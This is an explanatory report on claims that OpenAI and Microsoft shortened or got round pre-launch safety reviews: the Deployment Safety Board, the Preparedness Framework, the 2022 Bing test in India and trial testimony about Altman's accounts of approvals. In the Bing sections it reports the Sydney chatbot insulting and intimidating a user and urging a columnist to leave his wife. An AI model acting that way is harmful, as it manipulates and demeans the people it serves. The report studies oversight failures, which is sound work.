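# Reported shortening and bypassing of safety review before AI launches at OpenAI and Microsoft

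## What were these safety reviews, and who could stop a launch?

OpenAI develops the language models behind ChatGPT, and Microsoft, its partner and investor, builds them into products such as the Bing search engine. In 2022, according to press reports and sworn testimony, Microsoft tested OpenAI's GPT-4 in Bing in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the companies' joint body whose job was to review new models for major risks before release. In 2024, according to press reports, OpenAI compressed its testing of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date. The companies dispute parts of these accounts, and some of the sources spoke anonymously.

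Whether either launch broke a rule, and whether anyone could have stopped it, depends on what the two companies had agreed about safety review by then. They had published less about those terms than one might expect.

### What a review before launch does

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer doesn't choose each of its abilities and discovers many of them only by testing, so a safety review before launch is partly an experiment. Testers try to get the model to do dangerous things, someone judges how far they got, and someone, often a different person, decides whether the product can launch.

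The model under test may not be the one that customers later get. A developer saves versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keeps changing the model afterwards, for instance by teaching it to refuse certain requests. Testers can work on the raw model, a copy they have deliberately trained for misuse, or the nearly finished product with its safeguards switched on. Results for the raw model give some idea of what a thief could do with it, but results for the finished product matter most to the public. That version tends to exist only shortly before launch.

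*OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), a paper for the UK government's AI Safety Summit, describes the tests of GPT-4, for example, at some length. Before release, outside testers looked at whether the model could help with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons or with cyberattacks, what risks came from connecting it to tools, and whether it could replicate itself. Experts put the same weapons questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy, but OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough by itself to produce such a weapon. Security specialists whom OpenAI hired found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of source code but was poor at turning them into working attacks. In preliminary experiments on early versions, the Alignment Research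 Center, a nonprofit, found that the model could not copy itself and gather resources without help.

OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious requests about cybersecurity. Making such fixes possible is a large part of a review's purpose, and a short timetable probably hurts this most, because nobody has time to act on findings that testers report the day before launch. OpenAI had time to make fixes to GPT-4. The model finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (a system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests), and OpenAI released it about seven months later, in March 2023.

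In a safety update of 21 May 2024, OpenAI (2024) said that more than 70 outside experts took part in the safety review of GPT-4o. It also said that it had turned weaknesses in earlier checkpoints into tests for later ones. This seems a sensible way to use the months before a model is ready, but the later checkpoints still need to be tested.

No regulator oversaw these reviews in 2023. The leading laboratories were mostly free to decide for themselves whether a system was safe enough to release, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2023 article *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up*. The DSB and OpenAI's later procedure are both rules the companies wrote for themselves.

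### The Deployment Safety Board

Both companies described the DSB in papers for the UK summit, dated 26 October 2023. Microsoft (2023) wrote in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies* that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, well before any regulation or outside commitment required them to. They had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one triggers a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", which presumably means putting it into a product such as Bing. For each review, the companies' own staff document how they looked for, measured and reduced risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations "as appropriate". By October 2023 the companies had put several models through this process, including GPT-4.

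After the joint review, Microsoft runs its own, in which staff examine the model inside the product, where they can add safeguards and measure their effect. For Bing's chatbot, Microsoft listed content filters, a limit on the number of exchanges per session and a release in stages, so that it could fix problems before more people had access. Difficult questions go to a Responsible AI Council, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, co-chaired. Scott had also led Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI in 2019, TIME reported, so one of the council's two chairs was also a main champion of the partnership.

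OpenAI used stronger language about the DSB than Microsoft, which wrote of review but never quite of approval. In its paper, OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". The board can stop a launch if the company needs its approval, but a company that only has to submit to a review can listen to the board and launch anyway.

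One verb in a summit paper is weak evidence, but there is little else to go on. Neither company's description of the board names its members, gives a voting rule or explains what happens after a refusal. The descriptions also don't state the threshold or define deployment, so it is unclear whether a trial on a limited group of users in one country needs the board's approval. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, which lists the public references to the DSB, calls the details "opaque."

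The DSB reviews deployments and has no say over whether to train a model. It covers both companies, so Microsoft could not claim that the rules applied only to OpenAI's launches. OpenAI says GPT-4 was the first deployment that qualified for the board's review, so the board had processes from 2021 but no case to use them on until GPT-4. If Microsoft did test that model in India in 2022 without approval, it did so the first time the rules applied.

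OpenAI's paper said that the company did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models (the numbers that make up a trained model) to anyone outside OpenAI except Microsoft. A company that has the weights and its own data centres can run the model itself, so OpenAI probably had no way to turn the model off in Microsoft's products. A refusal by the DSB would therefore have had to be enforced through the agreement between the companies.

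### The Preparedness Framework in May 2024

In December 2023 OpenAI added its own written procedure for testing models for catastrophic risks and deciding whether to release them. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), dated 18 December, was the version in force when GPT-4o came out the following May. It defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people.

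The Preparedness team starts the work by testing models in four categories: cybersecurity; persuasion; model autonomy, meaning the ability to gather resources, copy itself or carry out AI research without human help; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It rates the risk in each category as low, medium, high or critical. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, a model is "low" if it is about as useful as a textbook or search engine, and "medium" if it gives meaningful help to experts. It is "high" if someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, could use it to create a threat, and "critical" if anyone could.

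The team rates each model twice. For the first rating, it tests without safeguards and tries to produce the worst case it knows of, using raw models with carefully written prompts and versions trained for a particular misuse. For the second, it runs the same tests with safeguards in place. It is supposed to repeat both ratings as often as needed before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model more than doubles.

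The ratings go onto a scorecard. OpenAI may release a model only if its risk with safeguards is rated medium or lower, and may continue developing it only if that risk is rated high or lower. These rules are fairly firm, but their effect depends heavily on who decides the rating. OpenAI itself called its thresholds speculative, and the sample scorecard has "X%" where the test results would go. That was reasonable in late 2023, when the science was young, but it left much to judgment.

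The Preparedness team reports to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of people from across the company, which assesses the case. The SAG's chair sends the case to OpenAI's leadership with a draft of what to do next and shares it with the board of directors. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, including on changes to the scorecard and the framework itself. So the person who decides whether to launch also decides, subject to the board, whether the model counts as "medium".

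The SAG has little independence from OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members and chair in consultation with the board. The membership rotates yearly. The group's instructions are to recommend safeguards that disrupt as little as possible without compromising safety, and to treat a pause as the last resort. OpenAI states explicitly that the leadership can also decide without the SAG, and that the group has no ability to "filibuster".

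The arguments for this arrangement are that one identifiable person answers for the decision and that a committee cannot block an urgent fix by failing to meet. The board of directors can reverse that person's decision or order a different course, and OpenAI promised to give the board documents without its having to ask. Reuters put the power to reverse decisions in its headline, *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). But the leadership decides first, and its decision stands unless the directors act, so the launch goes ahead by default if they are slow or have an incomplete picture.

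OpenAI ended the framework with two hypothetical cases, one about a model that scores "high" on persuasion and one about a forecast of "critical" risk in cybersecurity. In both, the SAG accepts the evidence, the leadership agrees with the SAG, and the board does not overturn the decision. Neither case shows the chief executive rejecting the SAG's advice.

OpenAI's framework provided for monthly reports, audits by independent outsiders and a fast track for emergencies, but it did not set a minimum number of days for testing before a launch. A week of tests would therefore not by itself breach the framework, though it may be bad practice. In its update of 21 May 2024, OpenAI acknowledged that it would need to introduce "additional time for safety testing before major launches" as it moved towards its next frontier model. The same update described an unchanged decision process, in which the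 SAG recommends, the leadership decides and the board oversees.

### Advisory, binding, compressed, bypassed

An advisory review is one whose adverse finding the launching executives may ignore, both lawfully and in practice. The SAG's review is of this kind. If the group recommends holding a model back for a month, the chief executive can thank its members and launch on Tuesday. (The board might then step in, but that would be the board's power and not the SAG's.)

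A review is binding if a launch is not allowed to go ahead without its approval. Building inspectors often have this power, because tenants can't move in until the inspector issues a certificate. The DSB's review was binding if OpenAI used the word "approves" in its usual sense, but under Microsoft's wording it could have been advisory.

Compression means that a review takes place in less time than its reviewers planned or wanted, as when testers plan for four weeks and get one. This does not necessarily ruin the review. After reports in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its testing times, the company's Johannes Heidecke said that automation had helped it strike "a good balance", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Faster tools can do the same work in fewer days, at least for tests that a machine can run, but outsiders mostly cannot tell how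 much of the review those tests make up.

A bypass is a release that reaches users without a review that the rules required. Suppose a company's rules require a safety board's approval, and a product team turns on a new model for some customers before the board has met. That is a bypass even if the model did well in testing. Whether a release counts as a bypass depends on what the rules said, and there is little public information about the DSB's rules.

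### Dates

OpenAI announced its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which oversees major model releases, in May 2024, according to its update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can still approve or reject the recommendations of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). In sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former director Tasha McCauley spoke of growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

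| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Microsoft and OpenAI set up the DSB's processes, by Microsoft's account. |
| 2022 | GPT-4 finishes training in August. Microsoft tests it in Bing in India without the DSB's approval, according to press reports and testimony that are partly in dispute. |
| February 2023 | Bing's new chatbot demands that a *New York Times* columnist leave his wife. Scott calls the conversation an "outlier", and Microsoft changes the chatbot, as TIME reported. |
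| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4. |
| 26 October 2023 | Both companies describe the DSB in papers for the UK AI Safety Summit. |
| November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days. |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the beta version of the Preparedness Framework. |
| May 2024 | OpenAI launches GPT-4o, after about a week of catastrophic-risk tests according to press reports. Later in the month it announces the SSC. |
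| April 2025 | OpenAI publishes a revised Preparedness Framework, shortly after reports of shorter safety reviews. |
| May 2026 | McCauley's testimony about the board's oversight becomes public in Musk's lawsuit. |

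## What happened when Microsoft tested Bing in India?

Microsoft says it began testing a chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020. That was almost two years before OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and neither company disputes this timeline. The argument is about whether Microsoft put GPT-4 into the Indian version of Bing in the last months of 2022 and, if so, whether the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved it.

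Microsoft had the model by then. Its safety work on the new Bing began with "exploratory analyses of GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022", according to *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's public account of how it tried to make the product safe. Microsoft and OpenAI ran red-team tests, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The testers used the model without any added safeguards and tried to make it produce harmful answers. So OpenAI knew that Microsoft was experimenting with GPT-4 and helped it do so, but releasing the model to users in India would have gone beyond this testing.

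If the finished GPT-4 reached Indian users in 2022, it did so only in about the last four months of the year, after the test had run without it for nearly two years. A statement by Microsoft about "the India tests" could therefore be true of most of the test but false of its final months.

### The complaints on the support forum

On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), an article in Fortune, described the exchange. By Gupta's account, Sydney "became rude" after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta talked of reporting it, the chatbot replied that this was useless: "No one will listen to you or believe you." When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, Sydney called that "a futile and desperate attempt".

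At least one other user complained, writing in a forum post quoted by Semafor that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". A customer service representative, who had presumably not been told about the test, wrote on the forum that she wasn't sure she understood and asked whether this was a Bing issue.

Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment on the exchange when Fortune asked. The best reason to believe them is that they date from November, when a hoaxer would have had little to copy, since Sydney's outbursts became widely known only in February 2023. Gary Marcus, an AI expert and author, first thought the post was a hoax but then decided it wasn't. Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic, who spotted the post in February, thought Microsoft had also tested Sydney in Indonesia.

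The posts are weak evidence about which model Sydney ran on. Its insults in November resemble those users received in February 2023, when Bing did run on GPT-4, so one could reasonably infer that the same model produced both. But Microsoft also steers its chatbot with standing instructions, which it calls a metaprompt, and a different model given similar instructions might well have used a similar tone.

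Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's chief executive for advertising and web services, tweeted in February 2023 that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year "with no one complaining". He added that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type". According to Semafor, he later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases.

Whether or not the model was GPT-4, Microsoft was testing a chatbot on the public. Some users complained on Microsoft's own website that it was abusive, and the executive in charge said he had not heard about it. A public trial works as a safety test only if someone reads the users' feedback. Semafor's reporter was willing to forgive executives for missing a few forum posts, but she was less forgiving about the general risk, because in 2016 Microsoft had to take its Twitter chatbot Tay offline less than 24 hours after release when it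 began posting racist and sexist messages.

### The launch in February 2023

Microsoft launched the new Bing in February 2023 as a limited preview for users who joined a waiting list and signed in with a Microsoft account. Microsoft says that before the preview, its experts red-teamed the product over numerous rounds, in addition to earlier red-team tests of the model alone. It says other testers looked for ordinary shortcomings without trying to attack the system.

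Microsoft also built an automated check for harmful content. One program simulated a user in conversations with Bing, and GPT-4 then labelled those conversations according to written guidelines. Staff refined the guidelines until GPT-4's labels largely agreed with people's. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, defended the preparations in a blog post, writing that much of the work was "without precedent", as Semafor reported.

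The hostile conversations started within days anyway. The best known was with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist. The chatbot gave its name as Sydney and produced messages declaring love for Roose, urging him to leave his wife, and expressing a wish to escape the search engine. The *Times* put the story on its front page. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab".

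Scott may have been right that this behaviour could not be discovered in the lab. The red teams had worked on the model and the product for months, and they either didn't find it or didn't manage to fix it. But if the forum post is genuine, Gupta, an ordinary user outside the lab, had found the problem more than two months before the launch, and Microsoft could have learned of it without releasing anything new.

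Microsoft then capped the number of exchanges users could have with Bing. Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search, wrote in a blog post that very long sessions could confuse the model and produce "a tone that we did not intend". When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing now said it preferred not to continue the conversation.

In its April account, Microsoft called the problem "conversational drift" and wrote that it had learned about it during the preview. This is hard to reconcile with its spokespeople's statement in February that insights from the Indian tests had helped inform the preview. The tests may have helped in other ways, but the most important lesson that February came from the preview, by Microsoft's own description, and its account of the safety work does not mention India.

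Microsoft did not officially confirm until mid-March that the Bing preview had been running on an early version of GPT-4 for the past five weeks, according to *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023). By then it had nearly eliminated the waiting list. Microsoft was thus willing to give users GPT-4 before OpenAI had released or announced it, which makes a similar arrangement in India more believable but does not prove one.

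When OpenAI announced GPT-4, it said it had spent six months making the model safer. If those six months ended with the March release, the version Bing's users got in February lacked about the last month of that work, and a version running in India when Gupta complained in November would have had only about two months of it. That earlier version could have behaved noticeably worse than the model OpenAI later described to the public, so a review of the March model would have been little evidence of how safe the November one was.

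### OpenAI's warning

In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the then-unreleased GPT-4 to its search engine. According to Business Standard's summary of the story, *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023), the warnings were about inconsistencies in the model. The summary does not name who gave the warning or report that OpenAI asked Microsoft to wait.

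The warning concerned the launch of the new Bing, not the Indian test, so it can't show that Microsoft lacked approval for anything in 2022. If the *Journal*'s report is accurate, people at OpenAI had doubts about Microsoft's plans and Microsoft went ahead. A review body may have formally approved the launch and attached a warning, or Microsoft may have been free to ignore the review.

The same story helps explain the hurry. OpenAI gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before releasing ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, the month of Gupta's complaint. Microsoft was already starting to build OpenAI's models into Bing, and some of its employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing. Others argued that the Bing team could learn from how people used ChatGPT. The two companies were reviewing each other's models while competing, to some extent, for the same users.

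### What Kokotajlo saw and what he was told

The allegation about the DSB became public in June 2024, when a group of current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress and had resigned in April 2024. The *New York Times* published his account in a report by Roose, who had also had the Sydney conversation, and the NZ Herald reprinted it.

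Kokotajlo made several claims, and they don't all have the same standing.

Kokotajlo said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Microsoft agrees that it tested a chatbot there, but says the testing began in 2020. The *Times* did not explain how Kokotajlo knew about the new version.

He said that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Their belief is some evidence that it did, because people who work with a model every day may well recognise its output, and some of them may have had better evidence than that. But the *Times* did not report how many employees believed this or why.

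Kokotajlo said that someone, whom the *Times* did not name, had told him Microsoft did not get the DSB's approval before the test. The allegation of a bypass depends entirely on this secondhand claim. The *Times* did not describe Kokotajlo as a member of the board, and a forecaster would not normally have seen the board's records.

He also said that the board learned of the tests through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from rolling it out more broadly. This is probably second-hand too, since the *Times* put it in the same sentence as what Kokotajlo had been told. Inaction is also hard to observe from a distance, because a board member might have objected in private, or asked for changes and got them, without a researcher elsewhere in the company hearing about it.

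According to the *Times*, Kokotajlo himself observed that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the DSB, rarely seemed to slow anything down. He was well placed to notice that launches kept happening on time. Whether they should have been slower is a matter of opinion, and he would probably want more caution than most people, since he put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 per cent.

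The timing in this account is unclear. If the "series of reports" means complaints like Gupta's in November 2022, the board may have had more than two months to object before the February launch. If it means the newspaper stories of February 2023, the preview had already begun, and the broader rollout would be the opening of Bing to nearly everyone in March. The board would then have had only weeks to object, while Microsoft was visibly still repairing the product. The first version is considerably more damaging, but Kokotajlo's published remarks don't make clear which is correct.

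There is little reason to doubt that he meant what he said. When he left OpenAI, he refused to sign a clause that would have barred him from criticising it, and he was prepared to lose equity worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his wealth. OpenAI later said that it had never taken back vested equity and would not do so. But his sincerity doesn't show that the person who told him about the approval was reliable.

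Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was unimpressed, pointing out that the Bing story was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint, that it rested on what "some employees believed", and that Microsoft denied it. The public evidence was indeed thin. But Platformer was a little careless in treating the complaint as one about a lack of proper testing. Kokotajlo alleged a lack of approval, so Microsoft could have broken the rule even if it had tested the model thoroughly.

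Platformer also attributed the thin evidence to confidentiality agreements that stopped employees from saying more. That seems plausible, and the employees' open letter complained about the same restriction, but it doesn't help establish whether more evidence exists.

OpenAI did not answer the claim about India in the *Times* report. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", and that employees could raise concerns in several ways, including an anonymous hotline.

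### Microsoft's replies

Microsoft's statements changed over time, mostly in how definite they were.

In February 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson, Caitlin Roulston, told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature built on "earlier models", which the company had started to test in India towards the end of 2020, as Mollman reported. Semafor received nearly the same statement. The statement describes what Microsoft started with in 2020 and doesn't rule out that the Indian chatbot later ran on a newer model. Roulston did not say which model was answering Gupta in November 2022, or whether the "earlier models" were Microsoft's or OpenAI's.

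In June 2024 Frank Shaw, another Microsoft spokesperson, told the *Times* that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, and that a predecessor to the safety board had reviewed and approved it. By his account, Microsoft did not bypass the board, because the 2022 tests in India involved no OpenAI model for it to review.

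In April 2026, the Indian regional news outlet Madhyamam reported that Microsoft had reversed itself after The New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI. According to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), the company confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, which would mean Shaw's denial was wrong.

Madhyamam is a weak source for such an important point. It quotes no statement from Microsoft, names no spokesperson and gives no date for the confirmation, and most of its article relays The New Yorker's findings. A writer summarising someone else's investigation could easily have turned a vague or partial comment into a "confirmation". Even if Madhyamam is right, it reports only that Microsoft confirmed the presence of GPT-4, not that the company admitted lacking approval.

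It seems somewhat more likely than not that the Indian test included GPT-4, though no single piece of evidence for this is strong. Microsoft had the model at the time, some people at OpenAI thought they were seeing it, the chatbot's replies resembled those of the later GPT-4 version, and there is one poorly sourced report that its use was confirmed. However, a named spokesperson flatly denied it on the record. Microsoft could settle the matter by saying which models it ran in India between August and December 2022.

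### A predecessor to which board?

Shaw's remark about a predecessor also seems to conflict with the companies' earlier papers for the UK summit. Microsoft dated the DSB's processes to 2021, and OpenAI called GPT-4 the board's first case. If both papers are right, it is hard to see why a predecessor would have been reviewing GPT-4 in early 2023.

An innocent explanation is possible, since companies often reorganise committees. The companies may have agreed on a procedure in 2021, run it through an informal group for a couple of years, and only later given that group a name and a fixed membership. "Predecessor" would then be an overly formal term for the same people doing the same job, and a paper that mentions "processes" rather than a board would also be accurate.

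The less innocent possibility is that no settled body existed in 2022, and that the summit papers made the arrangement sound more established than it was. In that case Kokotajlo's informant would have been right that Microsoft had no approval from the DSB, but only because the DSB did not exist yet. The important question would then be whether whatever body preceded it had to approve a trial on users in India. Shaw did not say that it had approved one, and he had no need to, since he maintained that the trial involved no OpenAI model.

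The report of a later confirmation is weak, but it matters a great deal because Microsoft's defence of the Indian test rested entirely on the claim that GPT-4 was not in it. Without that claim, the company's published statements show approval only for the 2023 release, not for the test. Microsoft could still argue that a limited trial did not count as a deployment under the companies' rules, which neither company has published in enough detail to check. As far as the public record shows, it has not made that argument.

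The two sides also disagree less than they seem to about what happened after the test. Kokotajlo said that the board did nothing to stop the wider rollout, and Shaw said that the board's predecessor approved the release. Both accounts are consistent with reviewers who learned late about an unapproved test, looked at the product, and let it go ahead, but the two sides differ on whether that was a real review.

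### Rosie Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety and policy at OpenAI, testified on 7 May 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk's lawyers called her. She spoke under oath about things she had seen herself, so her account of how OpenAI treated safety work in these years is stronger evidence than most of the accounts quoted so far.

According to the Piedmont Exedra, Campbell said OpenAI became less focused on research and more on commercial products while she was there. After the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back, she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. At the end of 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do whatever a person can). She could have sought another post at the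 company but saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and she left.

Other accounts of her evidence are similar. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, she described a research organisation where people could talk about AGI safety, which then became more focused on product. Business Insider, as quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, wrote that a slow erosion of the safety teams prompted her to leave.

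OpenAI's work needs enormous computing power, and the company got much of it through its deals with Microsoft. Under cross-examination, Campbell accepted that commercial AI products required that computing power, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her small concession points to the strongest argument for OpenAI's side, which is that without Microsoft's computers there might have been no frontier models for anyone to make safe. A company that dependent on Microsoft would probably hesitate to confront it over a test in one country.

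Neither the Piedmont Exedra nor Big Technology reports Campbell saying anything about the Indian test. Both accounts describe her testimony about OpenAI's priorities, which makes a weak response to a bypass easier to imagine without showing that one took place. Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury rejected Musk's suit later that month. The verdict doesn't settle what was running in Bing in 2022 either, because the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission.

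### Claims and replies

| Claim | Source | Kind of knowledge | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney insulted a user in India in November 2022. | Gupta's forum post, in Mollman | First-hand, but Fortune could not authenticate the replies | Microsoft did not comment on the exchange. Parakhin conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases. |
| OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of the new Bing. | *Wall Street Journal*, in Business Standard | Second-hand summary of a press report | Business Standard gives no reply from either company. |
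| The new Bing ran on an early GPT-4 from February 2023. | Microsoft, in Morris | The company's own statement | None; both companies agree. |
| The Indian test in 2022 used GPT-4. | Kokotajlo, in the NZ Herald | What some OpenAI employees believed | Shaw denied it in 2024. Madhyamam reports a later confirmation but quotes no statement. |
| Microsoft did not have the DSB's approval for the test. | Kokotajlo, in the NZ Herald | Someone told him | Shaw said that the test used no OpenAI model and that a "predecessor" of the board approved the 2023 release. |
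| The board learned of the test and did nothing to stop the wider rollout. | Kokotajlo, in the NZ Herald | Probably something he was told | Shaw disputed his account and pointed to the approval of the 2023 release. |
| OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. | Kokotajlo, in the NZ Herald | His own impression as an employee | OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record. |
| OpenAI moved from research towards commercial products. | Campbell, in the Piedmont Exedra | Her own observation, under oath | Under cross-examination she agreed that commercial products needed large amounts of computing power. |

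## What was OpenAI's board told about safety approvals?

OpenAI's directors should have been able to find out whether the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) had approved Microsoft's test in India. They governed the nonprofit that controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, as they did in November 2023. Former directors have since testified that Altman left out or misrepresented important facts about safety reviews.

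Press reports call both the DSB and OpenAI's directors "the board", which can be confusing. The DSB reviewed models, while the directors oversaw the company and relied heavily on Altman for information about it.

The same reports tend to merge three allegations, any of which could be true even if the others are false. Altman allegedly told the directors that the DSB had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 when it had approved only one. He allegedly did not mention the Indian test. He also allegedly told Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, that the legal department had said a new model didn't need to go to the DSB.

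Most of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes excerpts from the depositions, including that of Tasha McCauley, a director who voted to fire Altman. A lawyer asked her whether each of six incidents was among the reasons for the firing, and she agreed that all six were. Three of them concerned the DSB. But she was mostly agreeing to the lawyer's wording, so her answers are better evidence of what worried the directors than of exactly what Altman said.

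### Three enhancements to GPT-4

In the winter of 2022, Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that the committee had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of an excerpt from a book about OpenAI by *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. GPT-4 finished training that August, so the meeting presumably took place around December, not long after the first known complaint about Bing's chatbot in India.

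McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's statement about the enhancements was a factor in his dismissal. Neither her published answers nor DeepLearning.AI's summary identifies the enhancements or shows whether OpenAI released the two that lacked approval. If OpenAI waited for the DSB to approve those two before releasing them, Altman misinformed the directors but nobody bypassed their review.

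He could also have been honestly mistaken. Perhaps the committee had discussed all three and he took that for approval, or a staff member gave him a careless summary. But a chief executive who isn't sure can say so, and the directors had good reason to care about the difference.

Little else is known about the DSB, but if Hagey's account is right, the committee could approve one change to a model without approving two others, so it wasn't simply approving everything. The account would also mean that some joint body was making decisions about GPT-4 in the winter of 2022, either the DSB itself or the "predecessor" that Microsoft's spokesperson later mentioned.

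### Silence about India

McCauley also agreed that one reason for the firing was Altman's failure to disclose that a GPT-4 test had been released in India without joint safety board review. Hagey's account matches hers. By the directors' account, Altman did not tell them about the test, but McCauley doesn't say in her published answers who did. Daniel Kokotajlo's story about reports of strange behaviour in Bing concerns how the DSB found out, not how the directors did.

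This testimony strengthens the case that the Indian test used GPT-4, which Microsoft denied in 2024. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, also described the test as a deployment of GPT-4 before the DSB had evaluated it. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to set a good precedent for more powerful ones. Two former insiders have now given this account under oath, while the denial came from a spokesperson who was not under oath. But neither insider worked at Microsoft, and both may have been repeating what colleagues told them.

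Saying that Altman failed to disclose the unapproved test also implies that he knew about it. The published excerpts don't show when he learned of the test or its lack of approval. His silence is hard to excuse if he knew while the directors were discussing GPT-4's safety, but if he found out only when they did, the fault lay with whoever should have told him.

### What Murati did about the new model

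Murati gave the most detailed of the three accounts, and she described her own conversations. The court played her video deposition on 6 May 2026. Peters (2026) reported the sequence of events in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

It began when Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had determined that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No."

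She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021 and later became its chief strategy officer. She testified that there was a "misalignment" between the two men's accounts and that she had confirmed that what they were saying was "not the same thing". To be safe, she then made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

By her account, Altman gave her a reason to skip the review, but she didn't trust that reason and the review took place, so there was no bypass. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, wrote that Altman had claimed legal clearance to "bypass" the safety board. The word "bypass" is a little misleading, because skipping the review wouldn't have broken any rules if a review really wasn't required.

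Peters doesn't report what Kwon said. Kwon may have told Murati that the model did need review, that his department hadn't decided, or that nobody had asked it. Any of these would contradict Altman, but only the first would show that the rules required a review. Kwon may also have given Altman a lawyer's answer, with several conditions, and Altman may have remembered the convenient part. Murati evidently didn't believe this, and she knew both men. But her testimony is stronger evidence that the two accounts conflicted than that Altman intended to deceive.

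People could honestly disagree about the legal question of whether a revised version of an approved model needs a new review, and a company that wants to move quickly will be tempted to decide that it doesn't. Whoever decides has a good deal of power over the reviewers, who never see the models that the decision exempts.

Murati had mixed incentives as a witness. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, a rival to OpenAI, and she testified that Altman undermined her and set executives against each other. But she called her criticism "completely management related", and she had wanted him to stay. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that she pressed the directors to justify the firing more fully because she feared the company would fall apart. Her support for keeping Altman in his job makes her fairly credible when she says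 that he told her something untrue.

### Was this GPT-4 Turbo, and was it in India?

In the exchange Peters quotes, Murati's questioner did not name the model, but McCauley's questioner named it as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The last of the six incidents was Altman's allegedly false claim that the lawyers had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. McCauley replied that the directors had seen "screenshots to that effect".

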